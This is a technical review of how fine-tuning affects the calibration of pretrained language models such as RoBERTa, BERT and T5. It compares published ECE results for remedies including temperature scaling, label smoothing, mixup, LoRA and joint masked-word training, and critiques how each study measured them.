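The evidence comes from the network's hidden representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each text before the final layer. He, Chen and Zhu plotted these with t-SNE, which draws each list as a point on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours close. Before fine-tuning, texts from different sources were easy to tell apart. Hiding half the words also moved a text's representation a long way, yet the model's predictions stayed calibrated. After fine-tuning on QQP, texts from the same source lay further apart, and texts from different sources were much harder to distinguish.

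This could explain the confidence on unfamiliar text. If a tweet and a Quora question have similar representations, the final layer will assign them similar confidence. Ulmer and colleagues suggested a cause like this for their results on Danish tweets.

However, calling this "forgetting calibration" would be misleading, because the classifier's final layer is new and RoBERTa had no calibrated confidence about question pairs to lose. If fine-tuning destroys anything relevant, it is the information that distinguishes one kind of text from another. The t-SNE plots are also fairly weak evidence, because the distances between separate groups of points mean little. A more direct test would put the original word-prediction layer back on the fine-tuned network and measure its ECE on hidden words again. He, Chen and Zhu have some stronger evidence, because training methods that kept the network closer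 to its pretrained state generally lowered ECE, mainly on new sources.

### Why cross-entropy keeps raising confidence

Forgetting isn't needed to explain why confidence also rose on the QQP examples themselves. The training loss is enough. For an example with correct label $y$, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

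Training raises the correct label's logit with a gradient of size $1 - p_y$ and lowers the other logits in proportion to their probabilities. The gradient on the correct label's logit is 0.10 when that label has a probability of 0.90, and 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. It never reaches zero, so confidence keeps growing, though more and more slowly.

Wrong answers hold this growth back. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the same confidence $p$ to all its training examples and gets a share $a$ of them right. Its average loss is

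$$L = -a\log p - (1-a)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = a$. As long as the classifier gets some training examples wrong, the loss penalizes overconfidence. A wrong answer at 99% confidence costs 4.6, against 0.01 for a right one. But once the classifier gets every training example right, the best confidence is 100%, whatever its accuracy on new examples. A classifier that is right on 99% of its training pairs and 91% of new pairs will tend towards a confidence of 99%, which is eight points too high for the new pairs.

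The same loss can produce good calibration in pretraining and overconfidence in fine-tuning. RoBERTa can't learn its pretraining text perfectly, because many gaps have several plausible words and training hides different words on each pass. Its accuracy on that text stays well below 100% and is probably close to its accuracy on new text, so confidence that matches one also matches the other. In fine-tuning, a large network can get all of a few thousand labelled examples right. Kong and colleagues blamed this kind of overfitting for BERT's overconfidence.

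*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues formally that training with cross-entropy, including supervised fine-tuning, should give calibrated models. The argument concerns a model trained on a whole distribution of examples. A classifier that has memorized a small sample doesn't fit that description well, so BERT's overconfidence after fine-tuning on small datasets probably doesn't contradict it.

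Confidence also grows on text outside the training set, because the same weights compute the logits for every input. If training doubles the gap between two logits for question pairs, it will probably widen the gap for tweets and Wikipedia passages too.

### Six influences on confidence during fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues followed the same process with RoBERTa and T5 on four datasets. They studied six influences on calibration: dataset difficulty, number of labelled examples, number of training steps, number of trainable weights, model size, and pretraining. They studied difficulty by comparing the datasets, and the table shows the results of varying the other five.

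| What they varied | Range | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | None to 1,024 per class, and up to 8,192 on MNLI | RoBERTa's confidence rose steadily; T5's fell at first |
| Training steps | Up to about 4,000 on SST-2 and 225,000 on MNLI | Accuracy levelled off while confidence and ECE kept rising |
| Trainable weights, using adapters | Layer widths of 1 to 1,024 | Accuracy stayed flat while confidence and ECE rose |
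| Trainable weights, using soft prompts | 1 to 50 added vectors | Accuracy and confidence rose at nearly the same rate, so ECE fell |
| Model size | T5 from small to 3 billion weights; RoBERTa from tiny to large | ECE fell where accuracy improved a lot and rose where it did not |
| Pretraining | Pretrained or random starting weights | ECE fell on SST-2 and AG News only; confidence in wrong answers rose |

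Adapters are small trainable layers added to a frozen network, and a soft prompt is a set of trainable vectors placed before the input.

Chen and colleagues describe two states of training. In the under-fitted state, accuracy and confidence both rise, and ECE goes up or down depending on which rises faster. In the over-fitted state, accuracy has stopped improving but confidence keeps rising, so ECE rises. They conclude that pretrained models do not learn to become calibrated during training, because confidence grows in both states whether the predictions are right or wrong.

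Adapters leave every pretrained weight unchanged, yet confidence and ECE rose as the adapters got wider, so overconfidence can develop without overwriting the pretrained weights. This doesn't rule out forgetting in He, Chen and Zhu's sense as the explanation, because wide adapters can still change the hidden representations a great deal.

Their fine-tuning method has the model classify text by filling a gap instead of using a new final layer. For a film review, RoBERTa completed "It was ___" with "bad" or "good". This allows a closer comparison with hidden-word prediction, which also involves filling gaps. RoBERTa was reasonably calibrated at filling gaps in ordinary text before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on labels it was badly overconfident at filling the gaps used for classification.

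### What Chen and colleagues dispute about pretraining

Chen and colleagues dispute that pretraining improves calibration, a view they attribute to Hendrycks and colleagues' image study. But they write only that their finding "somewhat contradicts" that view, and they don't show that pretraining makes ECE worse. They also worked only with text, so they can't overturn the result for images.

They offer two reasons for the conflict with earlier work. One is that earlier tests used datasets on which accuracy was still improving, so the models never reached the over-fitted state. The other is that nobody had measured how confident the models were when they were wrong. In their experiments, both pretraining and larger size made models more confident in their wrong predictions.

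The next table shows this for RoBERTa after ordinary fine-tuning. The training sources are MNLI, Amazon food reviews and Civil Comments (online comments labelled for toxicity). A test set from a different source follows each one. ANLI contains sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a model, SemEval contains tweets labelled for sentiment, and Implicit Hate contains tweets labelled for hate speech.

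| Test data | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Confidence when right (%) | Confidence when wrong (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (in-domain) | 85.90 | 96.24 | 97.60 | 87.36 | 9.50 |
| ANLI | 29.78 | 90.94 | 88.72 | 91.90 | 61.14 |
| Amazon (in-domain) | 90.90 | 98.17 | 98.91 | 90.84 | 7.28 |
| SemEval | 56.02 | 90.45 | 92.95 | 87.26 | 34.43 |
| Civil Comments (in-domain) | 86.94 | 98.15 | 98.86 | 92.91 | 10.09 |
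| Implicit Hate | 62.88 | 96.37 | 97.12 | 95.00 | 32.02 |

(Some of these ECEs are slightly too low. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but on Implicit Hate it is 1.5 points smaller.)

RoBERTa was almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On ANLI it was more confident when wrong, so keeping only its most confident predictions would probably have lowered accuracy.

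High confidence in wrong answers isn't always a sign of bad calibration. A classifier that is 90% confident in every prediction and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its average confidence in wrong answers is 90%. After temperature scaling, RoBERTa's ECE on MNLI was only 0.90%, but its average confidence in wrong answers was still 71.84%. So the 87.36% on that dataset should be compared with about 72%, not zero. If pretraining makes a model more accurate and its confidence rises to match, its confidence in wrong answers will usually rise too. Chen and colleagues' evidence that calibration worsened is therefore stronger where ECE also rose, as it did with more training steps.

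They also call Desai and Durrett's claim that pretrained models are calibrated in-domain "questionable", because a low ECE may come simply from high accuracy combined with high confidence on everything. This fits their own models. RoBERTa's in-domain ECE in the table is 67% to 80% of its error rate, so it was fairly close to full confidence in every answer. The explanation doesn't fit Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa, whose ECE on SNLI was only 22% of its error rate.

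Training length may explain the difference. If Chen and colleagues used batches of 16 examples, 225,000 steps on MNLI would be nearly ten epochs, and larger batches would mean more. Desai and Durrett trained for at most three. Both studies could be right, because they may describe the same kind of model at different points in fine-tuning.

### New sources and unrelated text

Testing on data from a new source does not always raise ECE. Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on DynaSent, a sentiment dataset designed to be difficult, and tested it on two easier collections of reviews. ECE fell from 17.10% on DynaSent to 12.48% and 9.30%, because accuracy rose by more than confidence. They write that ECE fell for every method they tried, but for ordinary fine-tuned T5 it rose slightly, from 8.38% on DynaSent to 8.71% on the Amazon reviews. They are still right that the difficulty of the new data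 matters as well as its unfamiliarity. Desai and Durrett's new sources were all harder for the models than the training sources, so their results can't separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity.

Chen and colleagues also tested their classifiers on text with no right label, using passages from novels and strings of 20 random words. After training on SST-2, RoBERTa had an average confidence of 98% on film reviews, 95% on novels and 96% on random words. After training on Yahoo questions, the figures were 90%, 72% and 78%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to SST-2 being the easier dataset, but the number of labels probably matters too, since confidence can't fall below 50% with SST-2's two labels but can fall to 10% with Yahoo's ten.

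Both this study and He, Chen and Zhu's found very high confidence on unrelated text after training on a two-label task. In He, Chen and Zhu's run it was higher than on the task's own examples, but here it was slightly lower, so which is higher evidently depends on the task. The novels came from a collection used in RoBERTa's pretraining, so pretraining on such text did little to lower the classifier's confidence on it.

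### Teaching a model to recognize its mistakes

Chen and colleagues then tried to lower confidence in wrong answers directly. They ran each fine-tuned classifier on held-out examples and noted which predictions were right. They trained a separate T5 model on these results to judge whether a prediction was correct, and used the probability it gave to "True" in place of the classifier's own confidence.

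On Amazon reviews, this cut RoBERTa's average confidence in wrong answers from 91% to 4%, while its confidence in right answers fell from 99% to 79%. The new scores separated right answers from wrong ones far better, but ECE rose from 7.28% to 19.27%. This is probably partly because the judge was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, although over 90% of the classifier's predictions were right. A judge trained this way tends to underestimate how often the classifier is right. Adjusting for the true share of right predictions might bring ECE back down.

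The method also needs a lot of extra labelled data. On Amazon, the held-out set had 78,741 examples, more than three times the 24,000 used to train the classifier. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation, since someone with few labels has to decide how to divide them between the training set and the held-out set.

The judge worked less well on unfamiliar data. On ANLI, it lowered RoBERTa's average confidence to 39% in wrong answers and 25% in right answers, so confidence was still higher in the wrong ones.

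### Confidence scores for models that write text

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracks fine-tuning in six generative models, from BART Base, a small model from 2019, to Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion weights. The models learned to translate English into Afrikaans, answer questions about a passage (the SQuAD dataset) or solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K). A written answer has no single class probability, so the paper compares twelve confidence scores. Some use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and others measure how much the model's answers differ over several runs with random units switched off. This gives 216 combinations of model, task and score.

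The study measured the scores with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) because translations are better or worse, not simply right or wrong. It rejects answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and follows the average quality of those that remain. PRR compares the area under that curve with the areas for random rejection and for an ideal order:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{conf}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

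A PRR of 1 means the order is ideal, 0 means it is no better than random, and a negative value means it is worse than random. PRR therefore measures ranking, as AUROC does. The study calls this calibration, but a model could have a PRR of 1 and still be far too confident in all its answers.

According to the abstract, fine-tuning made the scores worse in 112 combinations and better in 104, so its effect can't be predicted. These counts are hard to interpret because some of the twelve scores go up with confidence and others go down. For BART on SQuAD, PRR rose by 0.63 when the score was the average token log-probability and fell by 0.64 when it was the average token entropy, which is high when the model is unsure. Both changes mean the token probabilities became better at picking out good answers. The tally seems to include the fall for entropy as a deterioration.

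Average token log-probability is higher when the model is more confident, and its results are clearer. Its PRR rose after fine-tuning in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. It rose for all six models on SQuAD and for five on translation, but fell for four on the mathematics problems. For this score, the effect of fine-tuning depends on the task more than the near-even split suggests.

The number of statistically significant deteriorations also depends on the starting point. The study found 43 when it compared the final models with the models before fine-tuning, but only two when it compared them with the same models after one epoch. Some of the models don't yet perform the task before fine-tuning, so their confidence scores at that point may mean little.

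Later epochs still made a difference in some cases. In ten-epoch runs, PRR fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next. For Qwen's translations, the confidence score that was most useful in the first epochs was not the most useful later, so someone who picks a score after one epoch and then continues training could end up with the wrong one.

PRR also differed significantly with the number of training examples (100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000) in 31 of the 216 combinations when the number of epochs was fixed. More examples meant more training steps, so a second comparison used 2,500 steps in every run. Only 13 combinations still differed significantly, so much of the apparent effect of sample size may come from training length. Kong and colleagues' results for BERT could also reflect either sample size or training length.

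Token probabilities for individual answers often rose without any improvement in quality. Between the first epoch and the end of training, Llama 3.1's confidence rose while quality fell for 51% of its SQuAD answers. Confidence and quality moved in the same direction for only 37%. The study suggests that a high probability can mean an answer resembles the training data. It found a small positive link between confidence and similarity to the training examples on SQuAD and GSM8K.

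The study also fine-tuned the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and used the scores to pick out correct answers. After fine-tuning, the AUROC of average token log-probability ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 across the six models, where 0.5 is chance. It rose for four models, but for Qwen it fell from 0.69, the highest starting value, to 0.55.

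## Experiments that change how the model is fine-tuned

If ordinary fine-tuning removes something that helped RoBERTa's calibration, training methods that keep the network close to its pretrained state should calibrate it better. He, Chen and Zhu tried six such methods on the three pairs of datasets that Desai and Durrett used. They trained for three epochs, averaged the results of five runs, and did not apply a correction such as temperature scaling afterwards.

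### Six ways to stay close to the pretrained network

Adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning freeze all the pretrained weights and train a small number of new ones, along with the final classification layer.

Adapters are small modules placed after each sub-layer of the transformer. An adapter takes the list of numbers that represents a word (768 in RoBERTa's base version), compresses it into a much shorter list, expands that to 768 again and adds the result to the original. An adapter that outputs zeros leaves the network unchanged, and the narrow middle layer limits how much the adapter can change.

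LoRA works on the large weight matrices inside the attention layers. It leaves each matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights. With $r = 8$, $A$ and $B$ together have 12,288, about 2% as many.

Prefix tuning changes the inputs to the attention layers. For each word, attention compares that word with a "key" for every word in the text, then averages the corresponding "values", weighted by how well the keys match. Prefix tuning adds a few trainable keys and values in front of the real ones, as if the text began with extra words.

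Weight decay toward the pretrained weights trains the whole network but penalizes distance from the starting point $w_0$:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on the labelled examples. Ordinary weight decay uses zero in place of $w_0$, so it pulls the weights away from their pretrained values.

Mixout resets a random share of the weights to their pretrained values at each training step. He, Chen and Zhu tried shares from 10% to 90% and chose 90% for all three tasks.

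Joint training has the network go on predicting hidden words while it learns the classification task:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = \alpha L_{\text{mlm}} + L_{\text{cls}}$$

$L_{\text{mlm}}$ is the loss for predicting hidden words, and $\alpha$ is its weight. This loss needs no labels, so the text can come from any source. One version used the task's own text, and the other used WikiText-103 as a substitute for RoBERTa's pretraining text.

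In the WikiText version they also used distillation, which replaces the word the writer actually used with the original RoBERTa's probabilities for that gap. If the original gave "violin" 30% and "cello" 15%, the network has to reproduce those figures. The full loss is

$$L = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_i^0 \,\|\, p_i\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)\rVert$$

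The first term compares the original model's probabilities $p_i^0$ for each masked word with the current ones and is zero when they match. The second is the classification loss. The third penalizes large hidden representations $f(x)$. He, Chen and Zhu report that this last term acts much like temperature scaling and makes the model underconfident if $\beta$ is too large.

### Results for the six methods

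The table gives the ECE (in percent) on the training source, then on the new source.

| Method | SNLI / MNLI | QQP / TwitterPPDB | SWAG / HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.21 / 4.06 | 2.44 / 10.09 | 1.38 / 8.80 |
| Adapters | 1.32 / 1.98 | 1.37 / 9.84 | 3.25 / 11.13 |
| LoRA | 1.28 / 1.70 | 1.05 / 8.55 | 5.12 / 4.38 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.68 / 1.53 | 1.46 / 8.02 | 4.20 / 5.76 |
| Weight decay toward pretrained weights | 1.71 / 0.87 | 1.25 / 8.01 | 1.29 / 8.21 |
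| Mixout | 1.70 / 1.14 | 1.17 / 5.75 | 0.78 / 7.52 |
| Joint training, task text | 0.67 / 1.26 | 0.57 / 6.49 | 0.91 / 7.64 |
| Joint training, WikiText, distillation | 1.09 / 1.20 | 0.91 / 1.27 | 1.94 / 5.23 |

On both sources in the first two pairs, every method had a lower ECE than full fine-tuning. On MNLI, some of the scores are about as low as a test set of that size allows. The most striking result is on tweets, where joint training on the Quora questions lowered the ECE from 10.09% to 6.49%. Using WikiText instead lowered it to 2.86%, and adding distillation to the WikiText training lowered it to 1.27%.

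Results were more mixed on the third pair, SWAG and HellaSWAG. LoRA, prefix tuning and adapters were all worse calibrated than full fine-tuning in-domain on SWAG, where LoRA's ECE was nearly four times as high. Adapters were also worse on HellaSWAG. Their average ECE over the three new sources was 7.65%, the same as for full fine-tuning, so their gain on MNLI disappears in the average.

LoRA seems to have been underconfident on SWAG. On HellaSWAG, it matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning (about 43%) with half the ECE, so it was probably less confident there. If it was also less confident on SWAG, where it got 80% right, its confidence could easily have fallen below its accuracy. This explanation doesn't fit adapters, because their ECE rose on both sources.

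These methods also reduced accuracy. LoRA lost 2.0 points on SNLI, 2.7 on QQP and 4.0 on SWAG compared with full fine-tuning, and prefix tuning lost about 3 on each. Mixout lost 2.5 points on tweets. Joint training with WikiText lost less than one point on every source but gained almost two on HellaSWAG.

LoRA was much worse calibrated in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, with an ECE of about 15% on SNLI. Much of the gap may come from differences in settings such as the learning rate. He, Chen and Zhu tried six learning rates for LoRA and chose the one with the best accuracy.

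### How far to trust the comparison

Small changes in training can change ECE by as much as some of these methods do. When He, Chen and Zhu reran the full fine-tuning baseline of Desai and Durrett, they got an ECE of 8.80% on HellaSWAG instead of 11.93%. The learning rate and batch size were the same. The main differences were that the new run lowered the learning rate steadily during training and did not clip gradients to limit the size of each update. The 3.1-point difference is larger than the improvement on HellaSWAG from weight decay toward the pretrained weights (0.6 points), Mixout (1.3) or joint training on task text (1.2).

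Joint training also had an advantage in tuning. Its $\alpha$, $\beta$ and share of hidden words were chosen using validation data from both the training source and the new one. For adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning, only the learning rate was tuned, and only for accuracy on the training source. So the 1.27% on tweets is what joint training can reach when labelled tweets are available for tuning. Those tweets could also be used to fit a temperature, which is much simpler.

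The experiment supports the idea that closeness to the pretrained model matters for calibration. As $\alpha$ increased, the hidden representations stayed closer to the original ones and ECE fell, until $\alpha$ became so large that accuracy suffered.

It also weakens one form of the forgetting explanation, in which fine-tuning makes classifiers overconfident on unfamiliar text by making different kinds of text look alike inside the network. Both versions of joint training kept unrelated text easy to distinguish from other text, but the version that used only task text was more confident about the unrelated text than the other version was. Keeping the information about where a text comes from is not enough, because the final layer also has to use it to lower the classifier's confidence.

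Joint training took about twice as long as full fine-tuning on the first two tasks, and Mixout took 2.4 times as long. Weight decay toward the pretrained weights took no extra time. Adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning were at least as fast as full fine-tuning.

### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

In 2020, Desai and Durrett tested two remedies that take less compute. They fitted a temperature on held-out examples from the training source, and separately trained models with label smoothing of $\alpha = 0.1$. The table shows RoBERTa's ECE in percent.

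| Correction | SNLI | QQP | SWAG | MNLI (new) | TwitterPPDB (new) | HellaSWAG (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93 | 2.33 | 1.76 | 3.62 | 9.55 | 11.93 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.46 | 7.86 | 11.22 |
| Label smoothing | 6.38 | 6.11 | 8.81 | 4.50 | 8.91 | 2.14 |
| Both | 8.70 | 8.69 | 11.40 | 5.93 | 5.31 | 2.23 |

Temperature scaling more than halved the ECE on all three training sources and on MNLI, but it barely helped on HellaSWAG because the temperature fitted on SWAG was too low. The best temperature for RoBERTa was 1.10 on SWAG and 2.77 on HellaSWAG. For a question with four options and logits of (3, 1, 0, 0), the top option gets a probability of 81% without scaling, 77% at a temperature of 1.10 and 46% at 2.77. RoBERTa answers about 42% of HellaSWAG questions correctly, so only the larger temperature gives sensible confidence there, and it could not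 have been found from the SWAG examples. On MNLI the best temperature was 1.25, close to SNLI's 1.16, so the value fitted on SNLI worked well there.

Label smoothing did the reverse, for a reason that one can work out from its targets. Suppose a network would be perfectly calibrated with ordinary labels and gives its top label a confidence of $c$. If it learns the smoothed targets exactly, with three labels, its confidence becomes

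$$0.9c + 0.05(1 - c) = 0.05 + 0.85c$$

RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI is about 91%, so if it were calibrated without label smoothing, smoothing would lower its average confidence to about 82%, almost 9 points too low. The same calculation gives a gap of about 8 points for QQP and SWAG. The measured ECEs are roughly this size, at 6.38% for SNLI, 6.11% for QQP and 8.81% for SWAG, which suggests that label smoothing made a nearly calibrated model underconfident.

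Label smoothing lowers a model's confidence everywhere, whether or not the data have changed. On HellaSWAG, where an ordinary RoBERTa is far too confident, the reduction happened to be about right. On MNLI, where RoBERTa was only slightly overconfident, smoothing raised the ECE, and on tweets it lowered the ECE by less than one point. Desai and Durrett conclude that label smoothing is generally more effective than temperature scaling out-of-domain. That holds on HellaSWAG for both models, but on MNLI temperature scaling did better for RoBERTa and slightly better for BERT (an ECE of 3.61% against 3.74%).

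Two of their results are hard to explain. First, temperature scaling made smoothed models worse calibrated in-domain. An underconfident model should get a temperature below 1, which would raise its confidence and lower the ECE. They may have fitted the temperature against smoothed labels, which would keep the model underconfident. Second, scaling lowered BERT's ECE on SWAG from 2.49% to 0.85%, even though the best temperature was 0.99, which hardly changes any probability. Both the temperature and the ECE drop could be right if 0.99 is an average over the five runs, with some temperatures above 1 and some below.

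### Penalties built from altered examples

Kong and colleagues started with a much more overconfident BERT. They added two penalties to the cross-entropy loss, each computed on artificial examples made from the training data. Both penalties act on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the transformer processes them.

The first penalty uses examples that still resemble real text. For each training example, the method picks another at random and changes the first one's embeddings by at most 0.0001 per number to make its hidden representation more like the other's. It also mixes the labels, so if a post about motorcycles is shifted toward one about baseball, the target becomes 90% motorcycles and 10% baseball. The penalty grows as the network's output moves away from that target. Label smoothing is less targeted because it spreads the remaining 10% over every topic.

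The second penalty uses examples meant to fall outside the range of real text. The method creates them by changing the embeddings by 0.001, ten times as much as for the first penalty, in the direction that increases the classification loss the most. It then penalizes confident output on these examples, so the network learns to give all the labels similar probabilities outside that range.

Kong and colleagues' in-domain ECEs follow, in percent. The entropy penalty is an older method that penalizes confident output on the ordinary training examples.

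| Method | 20 Newsgroups, 15 topics | 20 Newsgroups, all topics | Web of Science, 100 fields | Web of Science, all fields | Yahoo, 8 topics | Yahoo, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no correction | 9.24 | 11.61 | 6.81 | 6.74 | 10.11 | 10.54 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.42 | 8.17 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.18 | 4.24 |
| Label smoothing | 4.35 | 6.15 | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.89 | 3.61 |
| Entropy penalty | 7.16 | 6.10 | 3.74 | 3.35 | 3.42 | 2.96 |
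| Kong and colleagues' two penalties | 3.69 | 4.43 | 3.24 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 3.42 |

The two penalties gave the lowest ECE on five of the six datasets, and accuracy changed by less than half a point. They helped even more with out-of-distribution inputs. BERT's score for flagging film reviews, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 21.65 to 63.92. Its score on the five held-out newsgroup topics rose only from 2.66 to 9.69, so the method still missed most texts from closely related topics. This score counts only thresholds up to 50%, which favours any method that greatly lowers confidence.

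Kong and colleagues also tested each penalty alone on the newsgroup data. The first accounted for most of the in-domain improvement. With a larger change to the embeddings, it reached an ECE of 2.77% on 15 topics, lower than the 3.69% for both penalties together, and accuracy rose by more than a point. On film reviews, most of the improvement came from the second penalty, which scored 55.40, compared with 43.87 for the first.

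Label smoothing reduced in-domain ECE on all six of these datasets, but Desai and Durrett found that it made in-domain ECE much worse. Both results make sense if smoothing lowers confidence by roughly the same amount for every model. BERT was overconfident by about 7 to 12 points in the first study, so lowering its confidence by about 8 points helped. In Desai and Durrett's study, overconfidence was only about 2 points, so the same reduction would have caused underconfidence.

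Temperature scaling also worked much less well here than it did for Desai and Durrett, leaving an ECE of 8.17% on the full newsgroup collection. The standard test posts in that collection are from a later period than the training posts, so a temperature fitted on held-out training posts may not suit them.

### Mixup

Mixup, a method from image classification, also trains on blended examples. It takes two inputs with their labels and averages both in the same proportion $\lambda$:

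$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, mixup blends an entailment pair with a contradiction pair and sets the target to 70% entailment and 30% contradiction. Words can't be averaged directly, so text versions of mixup usually average hidden representations.

Park and Caragea (2022), in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, mix easy examples with hard ones instead of pairing examples at random. They measure difficulty by the margin, the logit of the correct label minus the highest other logit, averaged over all epochs. Examples below the median count as hard or ambiguous. The method blends each example with the most similar and the most dissimilar example from the other half. The similar one is intended to help in-domain calibration, and the dissimilar one to help calibration on data from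 new sources.

The similarity measure compares the size of the loss gradient on each logit, which for cross-entropy is how far each label's probability is from its target. Examples therefore count as similar when the model makes similar errors on them, whatever their content. With two labels, as in QQP, the two gradient sizes are always equal, so every pair of examples is equally similar and the method can't tell the most similar examples from the most dissimilar.

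Their results for RoBERTa are still good. He, Chen and Zhu list them beside their own, with ECEs of 1.28% on SNLI, 2.18% on QQP and 1.12% on SWAG, and, on the new sources, 1.37% on MNLI, 3.96% on tweets and 1.86% on HellaSWAG. Only joint training with WikiText plus label smoothing has a lower average on the new sources. The MNLI figure varies a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. These runs used a training set-up closer to that of Desai and Durrett, so the HellaSWAG result is better compared with 11.93% than with 8.80%.

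### Combining remedies when labels are scarce

*Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* compares a dozen ways to improve calibration when RoBERTa is fine-tuned for ten epochs, on both the full training sets and 10% of them. The table gives the ECE in percent for a few of these methods on SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups. I leave out the third dataset, whose test set has only about 500 examples.

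| Method | SST-2, 10% of labels | SST-2, all labels | 20 Newsgroups, 10% of labels | 20 Newsgroups, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.42 | 4.13 | 11.37 | 9.51 |
| Brier loss and entropy penalty | 5.68 | 3.21 | 6.62 | 6.75 |
| Mixup | 6.46 | 3.61 | 11.22 | 8.72 |
| Ensemble | 4.88 | 3.10 | 7.51 | 7.90 |
| All of these together | 2.36 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 3.67 |

The Brier loss is the squared distance between the network's probabilities and the true label. With two labels, when the correct one has a probability of 99%, the gradient on the logit is 0.01 for cross-entropy and about 0.0004 for the Brier loss. The Brier loss therefore does much less to raise the network's confidence in answers it already gets right. Used alone, it lowered accuracy slightly when labels were scarce, but mixup and the ensemble made up for that. The full combination was more accurate than ordinary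 fine-tuning in all four columns.

Ensembles helped more when labels were scarce. With the full training sets, the members' predictions became more alike, which fits the explanation Xiao and colleagues gave for their own weak ensemble results. Adding mixup and the Brier loss kept the members' predictions more varied. An ensemble of two models doubles training and prediction time. A design in which the members share most of their layers added only about 16% to training time and did nearly as well on SST-2.

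All of these tests used data from the training source, so they give no evidence about new sources.

### Larger language models

Label smoothing also works for models with billions of weights. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma2-2B on three collections of instructions with example responses. At every token of the response, they spread 10% of the target probability over the model's vocabulary. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HellaSWAG and ARC-Easy (school science).

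ECE fell in all 27 comparisons, and accuracy changed by about one point at most. After training on one of the collections, ECE on MMLU fell from 5.0% to 1.2% for LLaMA3-8B, from 9.6% to 2.8% for Mistral-7B, and from 34.1% to 2.0% for Gemma2-2B. The Gemma2-2B drop is too large to come from a 10% change in the targets alone. The unsmoothed Gemma model had an ECE of only about 8% on the other two tests, so its MMLU result may be unusual. The published HellaSWAG figures for Gemma2-2B and Mistral-7B after training on one of the collections are also identical to the last digit, so one set is probably a copying error.

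Smoothing helped LLaMA3 models less as they got smaller, from 8 billion weights to 3 and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues explain this with a bound on how concentrated a model's predictions can be. The model computes its logits by multiplying a hidden vector by one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. If the hidden vector has few entries and the vocabulary is large, the model can't give one token nearly all the probability, so it has little overconfidence for smoothing to remove. Gemma2-2B fits this explanation poorly, because it is small and has the largest vocabulary but improved the most. They attribute its improvement to a cap that Gemma2 puts on its logits, but this is doubtful, because a cap should make extreme confidence harder to reach.

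*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) likewise uses label smoothing, after finding that instruction tuning made models more overconfident in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

*Bayesian-LoRA* learns a probability distribution over LoRA's matrices $A$ and $B$, where ordinary LoRA learns one fixed pair. A small random matrix for each controls the distribution. Each draw from the distribution gives a slightly different network, and averaging over several draws lowers the confidence of predictions that change from one draw to the next. A penalty during training stops the distribution from shrinking to a single point, which would turn the method back into ordinary LoRA.

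The paper reports an ECE 84% lower in the best of many cases, with about 1.2 times the training time of ordinary LoRA. The training used label smoothing of 0.1, and in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, smoothing alone cut Mistral-7B's ECE on MMLU by as much as 80%. Unless the rival methods used the same smoothing, some of the gain may come from it.

### Choosing a method

The most useful first step is to compare average confidence with accuracy on held-out examples, because most of these remedies lower confidence, which helps an overconfident model but harms one that is already calibrated.

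Temperature scaling is the obvious choice when new data is much like the training data and a thousand or more labelled examples are available to fit the temperature. It takes almost no time and brought RoBERTa's ECE below 1% on three large datasets.

With only a few thousand labels in total, temperature scaling may leave an ECE of 4% or more, as it did on most of Kong and colleagues' datasets. Training for fewer epochs then makes sense, as does trying mixup, the Brier loss or, if there is enough computing time, a small ensemble.

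If the new data will come from a somewhat different source, a temperature fitted on the original source may still be good enough, as it was for RoBERTa on MNLI. Weight decay toward the pretrained weights improved calibration even more there and took no extra time, but it lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

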